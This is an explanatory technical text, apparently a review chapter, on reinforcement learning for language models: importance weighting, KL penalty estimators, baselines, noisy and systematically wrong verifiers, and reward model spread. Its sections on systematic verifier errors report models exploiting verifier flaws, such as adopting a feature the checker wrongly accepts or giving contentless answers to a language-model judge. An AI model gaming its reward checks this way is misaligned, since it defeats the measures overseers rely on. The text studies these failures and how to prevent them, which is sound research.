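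Once the weights are capped, the weighted scores no longer average zero, so the baseline affects the gradient estimate's average as well as its variance. To correct this, Han and Hu estimate the covariance between the reward and the weighted score, which does not change when a constant is added to every reward. Subtracting the group's mean reward already does this if each answer has a single weight. If each token has its own weight, the method must also subtract the average weighted score at each position, which it can calculate because the vocabulary is finite.

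*Proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which many later methods build on, clips differently. If a token's probability has already risen by more than a set amount, say 20%, PPO blocks updates that would raise it further but allows updates that would lower it. Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026) show in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* that this can turn noise that would otherwise average out into bias. Suppose the true advantage of such a token is zero, but the estimate is equally likely to be σ or −σ. Clipping sets the positive estimates to zero, so the average becomes −σ/2, while the variance falls from σ² to σ²/4.

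### Clipping the weights or dropping them

A method can also drop the importance weights, which removes their variance but increases bias. This worked well in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A model with 8 billion parameters answered a question, read a critique from a much larger model, and wrote a second answer. Users would not supply critiques, so the aim was to make the model more likely to give the improved answer immediately. The correct importance weight is the probability of the second answer without the critique divided by its probability with the critique. These weights vary widely because a critique can change many tokens at once.

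Song and colleagues tested PPO's clipping, a direct limit on the importance weights, and training without the weights on logic puzzles and competition mathematics. Both kinds of clipping made training unstable, while dropping the weights gave the best accuracy. They therefore regard "mild bias as benign relative to the variance" from the weights. Their complete method, which also uses critiques, solved 80.2% of puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, compared with 37.3% for GRPO without critiques. On a standard mathematics test, it scored 54.8%, compared with 52.6%. These gains include the benefit of the critiques, so they don't measure how much dropping the weights contributed.

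Two other experiments had the opposite result. Bai and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on answers from earlier versions of itself, up to 16 steps out of date. They compared token weights with GSPO's geometric mean and with no weights, keeping the rest of the method the same. Token weights gave the best accuracy on new problems, while accuracy under the other two fell substantially during training.

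Hou used each batch of answers for 32 successive updates, so the last update relied on text from a model 32 updates old. The table gives the accuracy of two runs for each method.

| Treatment of old text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Token weights with PPO's clipping | 53.8%, 52.1% |
| GSPO, with clipping | 52.3%, 53.1% |
| No weights | 48.1%, 49.1% |
| Token weights without clipping | 48.0%, 46.3% |

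Accuracy with up-to-date text was 52.6%, so clipping recovered all the accuracy lost by using old text. Unclipped weights did no better than ignoring the text's age, and in one run they did worse. The experiment was small, but the gap between the clipped and unclipped methods was much larger than the difference between runs.

Dropping the weights helped Song and colleagues but hurt in the other two experiments, possibly because the text came from a different source. Without weights, the average update depends on the baseline, and Song and colleagues used the success rate of the first answers as the baseline. If 40% of first answers and all second answers are right, each second answer gets an advantage of 0.6, so the model learns to imitate it. The bias therefore pulls the model towards answers better than its own. When the text comes from an older version of the model, the bias doesn't have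 this benefit.

Clipping doesn't always keep training stable either. In another experiment, Bai and colleagues replaced the text-generating model only once every 64 updates. Training with CISPO, which limits the token weights but never ignores a token, collapsed at 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, and training with unclipped token weights collapsed at the two larger sizes. GRPO with PPO's clipping avoided these collapses but learned slowly. At 8 billion parameters, it took about 640 updates to reach 50% accuracy on the training problems, compared with about 200 for Bai and colleagues' method, which replaces PPO's clipping with a penalty for moving away from a recent version of the model.

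### Estimating a KL penalty

Penalties of this kind usually use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how much the model's probabilities π differ from those of a reference model, π₀. It is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the model's own outputs. The reference is often the model before training, in which case the penalty keeps the trained model near its starting point.

Nobody can add up the KL divergence over every possible answer, so training estimates it from samples. With r = π₀/π for each token, two common estimators are

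K1 = −ln r

K3 = r − 1 − ln r

K1 and K3 both estimate the KL divergence correctly on average, but K3 usually varies less. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and the probability of the first has fallen from 60% to 50%. The KL divergence is 0.020, and the standard deviation of a single estimate is 0.20 for K1 and 0.003 for K3.

Training needs the gradient of the KL divergence, however, and an unbiased estimate of the divergence can still give a biased estimate of its gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of using each estimator. The designer can subtract the estimate from the reward, so that it multiplies the score as any reward does, or add it to the loss, the function that training minimises, and differentiate it directly. The second method ignores how changing the model also changes which answers it samples.

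The table shows this calculation for a first token whose probability has risen from 60% to 90%. A positive pull moves the probability back towards 60%, and the correct pull is 0.161. The last column shows what Shah and colleagues observed when they trained two language models on mathematics.

| Estimator and position | Average pull | Standard deviation | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.161 | 0.36 | Stable |
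| K3 in the loss | 0.300 | 0.80 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0.30 | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.139 | 0.44 | Collapsed |

K1 in the loss adds noise without pulling the model back toward its starting point. K3 in the reward pushes the model further away from that point, which would explain the collapse. K3 in the loss, which GRPO made popular, pulls the model in the right direction but with the wrong strength.

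The models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Shah and colleagues tried four penalty strengths from 0.05 to 1, and training partially or completely collapsed at every strength when K3 was in the reward. Of the two stable versions, the unbiased one did better on every test. At a strength of 0.05, Qwen's accuracy was 6.2% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19.1% higher on college science questions, which were not part of its training. For Llama, the gains were 15.9% and 3.7%.

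Comparing K3 in the loss alone with K3 in both the reward and the loss isolates the bias more directly. Using K3 in both gives the correct gradient, as the table shows (0.300 − 0.139 = 0.161), and Qwen did better when Shah and colleagues trained it this way. When the text came from older versions of the model, all four methods were biased, but the same two remained stable and K1 in the reward still scored higher.

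These results are evidence against treating bias as harmless, but they don't contradict Song and colleagues, because dropping importance weights removes a large source of variance. K3 gives a steadier estimate of the KL divergence than K1, but using K3 in the loss gives a noisier gradient than using K1 in the reward, at least in this example. K3's gradients also had high bias and high variance in Shah and colleagues' small test model. The designer therefore accepts a bias without getting a steadier update.

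### Variance or aggressive updates

Some researchers doubt that lower variance is the main reason baselines help. In the example with rewards of 11 and 10, suppose each update moves θ by 0.1 times the estimate. Without a baseline, a single sample of B lowers the probability of A from 50% to 38%, while a sample of A raises it to 63%. Because both rewards are positive, training makes whichever output it samples more likely, so a few early samples of B can lead to more samples of B. With a baseline of 10.5, either sample raises the probability of A to 50.6%.

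In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) separated this effect from variance. They mostly studied the *natural policy gradient*, which in these simple problems divides each update by the probability of the sampled option. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, 5% to 22% of runs settled on the worse option, and the share rose with step size.

Chung and colleagues then used three options with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. Variance rises equally on either side of the minimum-variance baseline, so baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below it have the same variance. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best option, but some runs with the lower baseline and some with the minimum-variance baseline got stuck on the second-best. The minimum-variance baseline can be below 0.7, in which case sampling the second-best option still makes that option more likely. The researchers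 also prove that in such a problem, the minimum-variance baseline can lead to the wrong option while one with higher variance reaches the best option with certainty.

Low variance is not necessary either, according to Mei and colleagues (2023) in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*. The variance of the natural policy gradient has no upper limit, with or without a baseline. Training without a baseline may settle permanently on a worse option, but using the average reward as the baseline, with suitable step sizes, leads to the best option with probability 1. As the model concentrates on one option, the average reward approaches that option's reward, so further samples of it hardly change the model. The probability of choosing something else then falls slowly enough that the model keeps sampling the other options. Without the baseline, that probability can fall exponentially,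 and the model may never sample them again.

Garg and colleagues summarise the objection as variance reduction being "neither necessary nor sufficient" for convergence. The proofs establish this for the natural policy gradient in simple problems, but language models usually train with ordinary gradients and clipping, which already limit how far a single sample can move the model. For ordinary gradients, the variance in the two-option problem is bounded, and Chung and colleagues prove a more favourable convergence result. They still found that baselines affected how quickly the model committed to an option, both with ordinary gradients and in tasks with several steps.

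Training that eventually converges may still not find the best option within a limited number of updates. In one of Mei and colleagues' simulations, the best option earned 0.97 on average and the second-best 0.95, but each reward for the best option was either −2.03 or 3.97. The model started with an 88% chance of choosing the second-best option and took about 8 million updates to switch to the best one. Variance is still a good guide to how many samples training needs, even if it can't predict whether training will eventually settle on the best option.

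CoRPO, Garg and colleagues' own method, sets a minimum for the baseline to make updates less aggressive. Suppose four wrong answers receive rewards of −2, −2, −2 and −1. The group mean is −1.75, so GRPO gives the last answer an advantage of 0.75 and makes it more likely. With a minimum of 0, CoRPO gives the same answer an advantage of −1 and makes it less likely. Garg and colleagues trained models with 8 billion parameters to rate solutions to coding or mathematics problems. When trained on coding, the CoRPO model did better on mathematics than the GRPO model, and when trained on mathematics, it did better on coding.

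A baseline fixed at 0 would give the same average update as any other constant. CoRPO's baseline is 0 only when the group does badly, so it depends on the sampled rewards and biases the update. The better results could come from that bias or from the less aggressive updates, and the experiment does not separate the two.

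## Training against verifiers that make mistakes

The gradient examples so far mostly assumed that every sampled answer gets the correct reward. In practice the reward often comes from a *verifier*, a program or model that marks an answer as right (1) or wrong (0). Training with such rewards is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. Verifiers make mistakes. The *false-positive rate* ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts, and the *false-negative rate* ρ⁻ is the share of right answers that it rejects.

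Suppose the errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether the answer is right. A wrong answer then earns ρ⁺ on average and a right one earns 1 − ρ⁻. The gap between them is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

With a perfect verifier, the gap between the average rewards for right and wrong answers would be 1. With random errors, the gap is J. A baseline removes the average reward ρ⁺ that right and wrong answers share, so the errors multiply the average update by J.

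With a false positive rate of 0.2 and a false negative rate of 0.3, a right answer gets an average reward of 0.7 and a wrong one gets 0.2, so the difference, J, is 0.5. The bias raises the average reward by the same amount for all wrong answers and lowers it by the same amount for all right ones. Right answers therefore still get the highest average reward, and the incentive stays correct, as long as J is positive. The reward is also noisy, with a variance of 0.21 for a right answer and 0.16 for a wrong one, so estimating J with a standard error of half its size takes six answers of each kind.

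The table gives some measured error rates. The first two rows come from Gupta and Joshi. The others come from *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026), which used test sets with half the answers deliberately corrupted.

| Verifier | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, competition mathematics | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model judge, same problems | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
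| AceMath-7B-RM, school mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM, school mathematics | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, programming | 53% | 23.3% | 0.24 |

When rule-based checkers make mistakes, they mostly reject right answers written in an unexpected form, such as 12/36 instead of 1/3. Test suites for code tend to accept faulty programs instead, because the tests may never trigger the fault.

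### Backward and forward corrections

A designer who knows both error rates can make the reward right on average. Subtracting ρ⁺ from the observed reward brings the average for a wrong answer to zero, and dividing by J then brings the average for a right answer to 1:

corrected reward = (observed reward − ρ⁺) / J

If a verifier accepts wrong answers at a rate of 0.2 and rejects right ones at a rate of 0.3, the correction subtracts 0.2 from each reward and divides by J = 1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5. A reward of 0 becomes −0.4 and a reward of 1 becomes 1.6. A right answer then averages 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0. But dividing the reward by J divides its variance by J², so the variance for a right answer rises from 0.21 to 0.84.

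Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call this the *backward* correction. They contrast it with a *forward* correction, which needs only the false-negative rate, ρ⁻, and reweights the updates so that their average points in the right direction. In a simple version, an accepted answer gets a weight of ρ⁻ and a rejected one gets −(1 − ρ⁻).

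| Reward or weight | If rejected | If accepted | Average for a wrong answer | Average for a right answer | Variance for a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Backward | −0.4 | 1.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Forward | −0.7 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.21 |

The forward correction leaves the gap at J, so the average update is half as large as it should be, but the variance doesn't grow. Avoiding that growth matters most when the verifier is poor. If J is 0.1, the backward correction multiplies the variance by 100, and a small mistake in estimating the error rates greatly changes the result. The false-negative rate is also fairly easy to estimate during training. Cai and colleagues estimated it by having a small language model recheck some answers a rule-based checker had rejected.

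Neither correction adds information. In this example, the backward correction doubles both the gap and the standard deviation, so estimating the gap to the same relative precision still takes six answers of each kind. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes the correction of Cai and colleagues as effectively a change in learning rate. Even that change disappears when GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group, unless the designer applies the correction after the division.

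A correction can still help when errors shrink the reward but leave another part of training unchanged. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, with a fixed KL penalty, random errors lower the accuracy at which training settles. The errors weaken the effect of the reward but not that of the penalty, which keeps the model close to the original. The backward correction restores the balance between the two.

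Error rates can also differ between questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Without false positives, rates like these would make the signal about half as strong on hard problems as on easy ones. Correcting each group of problems separately would even out the signal, but it would also almost quadruple the variance on the hard problems.

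Cai and colleagues found that both corrections improved on uncorrected training in mathematics, and that the forward correction learned faster and was more stable under heavy noise. Gupta and Joshi report that when the verifier's false rejections depended on the format of the answer, the forward correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction. With real verifiers, the two corrections gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rule-based reward.

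El Mansouri and colleagues tested the backward correction by flipping verdicts at known rates. They used the version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Model and test | ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ | Perfect verifier | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, school mathematics | 0.2, 0.3 | 74.3% | 65.9% | 70.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, school mathematics | 0.2, 0.3 | 65.7% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
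| Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics | 0.3, 0.4 | 52.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, competition mathematics | 0.3, 0.4 | 52.8% | 52.6% | 53.0% |

The correction helped in every case, but both Qwen models were still less accurate than when trained with a perfect verifier. Llama-3.2-1B was more accurate with the correction than with a perfect verifier, which removing a bias cannot explain. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, which keeps the model from fitting its training problems too closely.

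The error rates of the reward models in the first table had to be estimated. The largest gain was 6.7 percentage points, for Llama-3.2-1B trained with AceMath-7B-RM. With the much worse programming verifier, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

For standard GRPO, Gupta and Joshi also had to replace the standard deviation of the observed rewards with an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation. At verifier error rates of 0.2 and 0.1, accuracy was 75.7% without correction, 75.4% with only the rewards corrected and 77.9% with both changes. They caution that these experiments left out PPO's clipping. Restoring it in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about six points, so noise may do less damage than the uncorrected results suggest.

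### Why random errors mainly slow learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how random errors change the course of GRPO training. In their simplest case, a model answers a question either rightly or wrongly, and w is the probability of a wrong answer. After GRPO's division, the average advantages of right and wrong answers differ by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. With a learning rate of η, each step lowers the log-odds of a wrong answer by ηw(1 − w)J/σ. A small change in the log-odds changes w by w(1 − w) times as much, so

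dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. If J is positive, w falls towards zero and the model ends up as accurate as it would with a perfect verifier. If J is zero, accuracy does not change systematically, and if J is negative, the model gets worse until it is always wrong. By this account, a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps needed.

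However, the delay grows late in training. With a perfect verifier, σ shrinks as the model approaches 100% accuracy, so GRPO's division by σ enlarges the last corrections, and the error rate w eventually falls in proportion to 1/t². False negatives keep σ from shrinking, so w eventually falls only in proportion to 1/t. At that stage, cutting w to a tenth takes about three times as many total steps with a perfect verifier, but ten times as many with false negatives. A run with a fixed budget can therefore end with a sizeable gap, even though in theory the gap would eventually close.

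Rad and colleagues tested the theory on a 3-billion-parameter model and about 10,000 Python problems. They flipped the verifier's verdicts at random and averaged five runs for each pair of error rates. The model solved 12.8% of the test problems before training.

| False positives | False negatives | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
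| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicts. But the runs lasted only 1,410 steps, too few to show whether the noisy ones would have caught up.

The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ because σ differs. When few answers are right, false positives affect many more answers than false negatives do, and they add more variance. At 12.8% accuracy, the equation predicts that learning is 2.3 times as fast with only the false negatives as with only the false positives. Above 50% accuracy, the advantage reverses.

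In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the verdicts on every answer to 40% of the questions, which leaves a J of only 0.2. According to Gupta and Joshi, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without flips. When verdicts were flipped for 50% of the questions, which makes J zero, the model did not learn.

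Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming problems and scored it mainly by the share of unit tests its programs passed. With a perfect verifier, the score late in training was 89.0%. Flipping up to 20% of groups lowered it by less than one point, flipping 30% lowered it by about two, and flipping 40% or more lowered it substantially. These differences are uncertain. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

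Flipping each answer's verdict separately did more harm than flipping whole groups at the same rate. At a 10% flip rate, the best score was 86.4% with separate flips and 89.1% with whole-group flips, compared with 90.0% without flips, although only two runs used separate flips. When all eight answers in a group are wrong, neither a perfect verifier nor one that flips the whole group causes an update, because all eight rewards are identical. With separate flips, the verifier accepts at least one wrong answer in 57% of such groups, and training reinforces it.

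### When the gap does not close

*Rate or Fate?* predicts that more computation can make up for random errors. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests this by giving Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters more attempts at each school mathematics problem. The accuracy gap persisted, and the benefit of extra attempts declined sharply.

False negatives also did more damage than false positives in that experiment, whereas the reverse was true for the Python problems. Both results are consistent with the equation, because false negatives become the more harmful error once the model gets most questions right. School mathematics is easier for these models than the Python problems were for the models trained on them, which may explain the difference, but neither experiment varied the starting accuracy to check.

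The same flips can also affect models very differently. Lv and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flips, even though J was 0.4, twice as high as in the run where Qwen lost less than four points. In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, the larger Qwen model lost over half its accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B was almost unaffected. Neither family is consistently more robust, and J alone does not predict the loss.

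*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) attributes such differences to what a model learned before reinforcement learning. The Qwen models it studied had been trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematics, while the Llama models had been tuned to follow general instructions. After more pretraining on mathematics, Llama behaved much like Qwen in reinforcement learning.

Earlier training is also central to a dispute over rewards that carry no information. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard mathematics test by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. J is zero for purely random rewards, so the model should not have improved on average.

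One explanation for the Qwen model's gains under a noisy reward is that PPO's clipping, which can turn noise into bias, reinforced the model's existing habit of reasoning in code. Another is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Other researchers found gains in other model families too and attribute them to the strength of the model. The dispute is unresolved, but the gains largely vanished on a newer competition, and Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. A good score on an old test is therefore weak evidence that a Qwen model learned from a noisy reward.

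### Errors a model can learn to trigger

Random errors follow no pattern that a model could learn. *Systematic* errors depend on some feature of the question or the answer, and when the feature is in the answer, the model can learn to produce or avoid it.

Suppose a verifier accepts any answer with a certain irrelevant feature. At first, 5% of the model's answers have the feature, and all of these are wrong. The other answers are right 20% of the time. The verifier accepts only 6% of wrong answers and rejects no right ones, so J is 0.94. But an answer with the feature always earns a reward of 1, while the others average 0.2. If the feature spreads to every answer, the average reward rises from 0.24 to 1 and accuracy falls from 19% to zero.

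The backward correction does not prevent this. It still gives a reward of exactly 1 to an answer with the feature when it uses the initial error rates. The correction is unbiased only when every wrong answer has the same chance of being accepted.

Egashira and colleagues deliberately introduced such errors while training two models on sums of decimal numbers, where they could check every answer exactly. Moderate random errors delayed learning without much effect on final accuracy. Systematic false positives did more harm, leading to either a *plateau*, where accuracy rises and then stalls below the level a perfect verifier would allow, or a *collapse*, where it falls, sometimes almost to zero. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a perfect verifier, 64.3% with one exploitable feature and 0.6% with another.

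Whether training plateaued or collapsed depended on what else came with the feature. The model adopted a whole way of answering in which the feature was common, rather than just adding it to otherwise unchanged answers. In the plateau, that way of answering included ordinary, mostly correct reasoning, and the model had little left to learn from once nearly every answer earned the full reward. In the collapse, it involved skipping the calculation, so each update made the model less likely to do the sum properly.

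Egashira and colleagues measured whether answers with a given feature were more or less accurate than average before training, and how common those answers were, to predict the outcome. Common features associated with wrong answers led to collapse. Rare features associated with wrong answers usually faded, because the model learned to do the sums before it learned to exploit the verifier's error. Rare features associated with right answers could still spread and cause a plateau. Unreliable errors were also less dangerous. Gupta and Joshi report that the model did not learn to exploit an error that occurred only half the time.

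Lowering a verifier's error rate can even make the trained model less accurate. Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that accepted wrong answers if they were close enough to the right one, and training reached a plateau. When they narrowed the accepted range to one side of the right answer, the verifier made fewer mistakes, but the models ended up less accurate. The errors no longer balanced out, so they pushed the models towards answers that were consistently too high or consistently too low.

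Systematic false negatives did less harm, because a model can learn to avoid them. When a verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the task. But if the verifier rejects all answers to one kind of question, the model cannot avoid the error and learns nothing from those questions.

Real verifiers can fail in the same way as these artificial ones. Gupta and Joshi describe 10 training runs against a language-model judge, 5 of which collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give answers with no content. Plesner and colleagues trained one model against a 4-billion-parameter judge. The model's score on real tests peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the reward from the judge kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 87.1% and hardly fell. This suggests that the model exploited the smaller judge, but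 there was only one run with each judge, and the researchers did not identify what the model had learned.

### Errors a model cannot trigger

A systematic error does limited damage if the model can't trigger it at will. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies gaps in the tests of a public set of programming problems. The original tests accepted 15.3% of programs that a larger set of tests rejected, though only about half of these programs were actually wrong. The errors were systematic, since a faulty program that passed once would pass every time. But each gap was specific to one problem, so the model couldn't learn a general way to exploit them.

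Gupta and Joshi trained models on the original tests and on the improved ones, with five runs of 400 steps each. They report that the original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow even over 800 steps.

Wrong answer keys are more harmful. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced correct reference answers with the model's own mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were meant to be wrong. About a sixth of the supposedly wrong answers were actually right, so the experiment somewhat understates the harm. Only rechecking the references helped. The forward correction failed even with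 the true error rates, because the errors favoured answers the model was already likely to give.

Gupta and Joshi use this distinction to reconcile studies reporting that an imperfect verifier is good enough with those reporting that noisy data is destructive. The first group flipped verdicts at random, while the second repeatedly rewarded particular wrong answers. They conclude that the most important factor is whether the model can find an error in the verifier and trigger it repeatedly. They draw on 58 studies, but the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, most tasks were mathematical, and several central results rest on a single run.

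### Choosing between a noisy verifier and a steady one

A designer may have to choose between a verifier whose errors look random and one that consistently measures something slightly different. Hou's experiment on school mathematics includes both. Training with a correct verifier raised accuracy from 18.3% to 44.4%. The table shows how much of that gain two runs kept with each flawed reward. The figures for the 30% flips come from a different set of problems and an earlier point in training.

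| Reward | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|
| Correct verdict, flipped 10% of the time | 91%, 106% |
| Correct verdict, flipped 30% of the time | 61%, 83% |
| Answer has the required format | 30%, 16% |

The format reward had no noise, and the model learned to satisfy it 97% of the time, but its mathematics improved little. With Hou's flips, too, the same answer to the same question always got the same verdict. The flips still acted like noise because there was no pattern for the model to learn. Checking whether a verifier gives the same verdict twice therefore doesn't show whether a model can exploit its errors.

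The noisy verifier was much less useful for picking the best of 32 finished answers than for training. With 10% of its verdicts flipped, it kept 57% of the possible gain, and with 30% flipped, only 14%. Training averages over thousands of verdicts, but when picking one answer, a single false acceptance may decide the result.

The break-even sample size is a useful guide here only if the bias stays fixed, as it nearly did in the programming tests with gaps. A low error rate at the start doesn't guarantee that the bias will stay fixed. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring error rates on the model's own answers at both the start and the end of training, and tracking a trusted score alongside the reward. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor substitute for these checks. One verifier was far more accurate than a standard mathematics checker on such a set, but it improved the trained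 model by only 0.8 points.

Designers can also combine the two kinds of verifier. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed when one step in ten used an exact verifier. Preventing a collapse required an exact verifier in every second step. The model usually kept the exploitable feature but learned to combine it with correct answers.

Importance weighting is another way to combine an error-prone verifier with an exact one. The designer could score every answer with the error-prone verifier, audit a random 10% with the exact one, and, for each audited answer, add ten times the exact verdict minus the error-prone one to the reward. A wrong answer that fools the error-prone verifier would then earn 1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1, which averages zero. The reward for such an answer has a variance of 9, but answers that the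 error-prone verifier judges correctly get no added variance. Auditing only 1% of answers, with a multiplier of 100, would raise the variance to 99. Both audit rates give the correct incentive, provided that training does not cap the large penalties or shrink them by dividing by the group's standard deviation.

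## Reward models that separate outputs too little

No program can check whether an essay is helpful in the way that one can check a sum. For such tasks, developers show people pairs of outputs, ask which is better, and train a network called a *reward model* to predict the answers. The reward model gives each output a score s. The usual training method assumes that people prefer output A to output B with probability

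1/(1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

The developers then use the scores as rewards in policy-gradient training. The whole procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*.

Benchmarks mostly rate reward models by *accuracy*, the share of pairs they rank in the right order. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are, so a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give a policy very little to learn from. Its reward spread, the signal in the reward's variance, is then too small, which can happen even when the scores contain no noise.

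### Accurate scores that are almost equal

Suppose a policy gives each of three answers a third of the time, and their true qualities are 1, 0.5 and 0. The table compares training on the true quality with training on two reward models. The last column shows how fast the average true quality rises at the start of training with exact gradients.

| Reward | Scores for the three answers | Pairs ranked correctly | Spread | Initial improvement |
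|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1, 0.5, 0 | 3 of 3 | 0.167 | 0.056 |
| Accurate model | 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 | 0.001 |
| Less accurate model | 1, 0, 0.1 | 2 of 3 | 0.202 | 0.050 |

The less accurate model improves the policy 45 times as fast as the accurate one, and almost as fast as the true quality does.

To see why, suppose the policy has a separate adjustable number, or *logit*, for each output, and that an output's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit. Training changes the logit of output y at the rate

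π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the output's probability, r(y) is its score and V is the policy's average score. If every likely output scores close to V, all these changes are tiny. An unlikely output with an unusual score hardly helps, because its small probability multiplies the difference.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for language models. The time that training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least

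C × spread^(−1/3)

where the spread is an average over the training prompts at the start of training. The bound holds whether one measures progress by the reward model's scores or by true quality. C depends on the size of the improvement, the length of the outputs, the strength of any KL penalty and how strongly the model's parameters affect its logits.

The main step of the proof shows that when the spread is low, the higher derivatives of the expected reward are small as well as the gradient, so the gradient can't change much until the parameters have moved a long way. Without this step, the proof wouldn't establish that training is slow, because a gradient that starts small could grow quickly.

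The accurate model's scores equal 0.5 plus 2% of the true quality, so their variance is 2,500 times smaller than that of the true quality. Under the general bound, this makes the minimum training time about 14 times as long. For policies with a separate logit for each output, Razin and colleagues prove a stronger bound, with the variance raised to the power −1/2, which gives a factor of 50, the actual slowdown in this example.

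Multiplying the accurate model's scores by 50 would remove the slowdown here, but rescaling is less useful in practice. Razin and colleagues point out that when the true gradient is small, noise may dominate its estimate from samples, and multiplying the rewards also amplifies that noise. In preliminary experiments, rescaling did not change their results. Adam, the optimiser they used, also adapts its step size to the size of recent gradients, which largely cancels the rescaling.

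The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps, so it leaves out the sampling noise of real training and may understate the harm from low spread. If each score also had random noise of a fixed size, detecting a gap 50 times smaller would take 2,500 times as many samples.

Accuracy alone does not guarantee fast training. For any starting policy with separate logits, some perfectly accurate reward model makes training arbitrarily slow, while another that ranks almost every pair wrongly makes it fast. The inaccurate model only has to score one good output far above all the others. Accuracy matters more when a reward model is used to pick the best of several finished outputs. Only the ranking affects that choice, so a perfectly accurate model is always optimal.

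### When a proxy teaches faster than the true reward

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a substitute for people's true preferences. They trained five new reward models on ArmoRM's rankings of different mixtures of Pythia's own outputs and outputs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They also made a sixth with perfect accuracy but low spread by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts.

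| Reward | Spread | Accuracy on Pythia's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers scaled each reward to have a total variance of 1 across all prompts and outputs, so a spread of 0.256 means only about a quarter of the variation in ArmoRM's scores was between outputs for the same prompt. The rest was between prompts, and a baseline for each prompt removes it.

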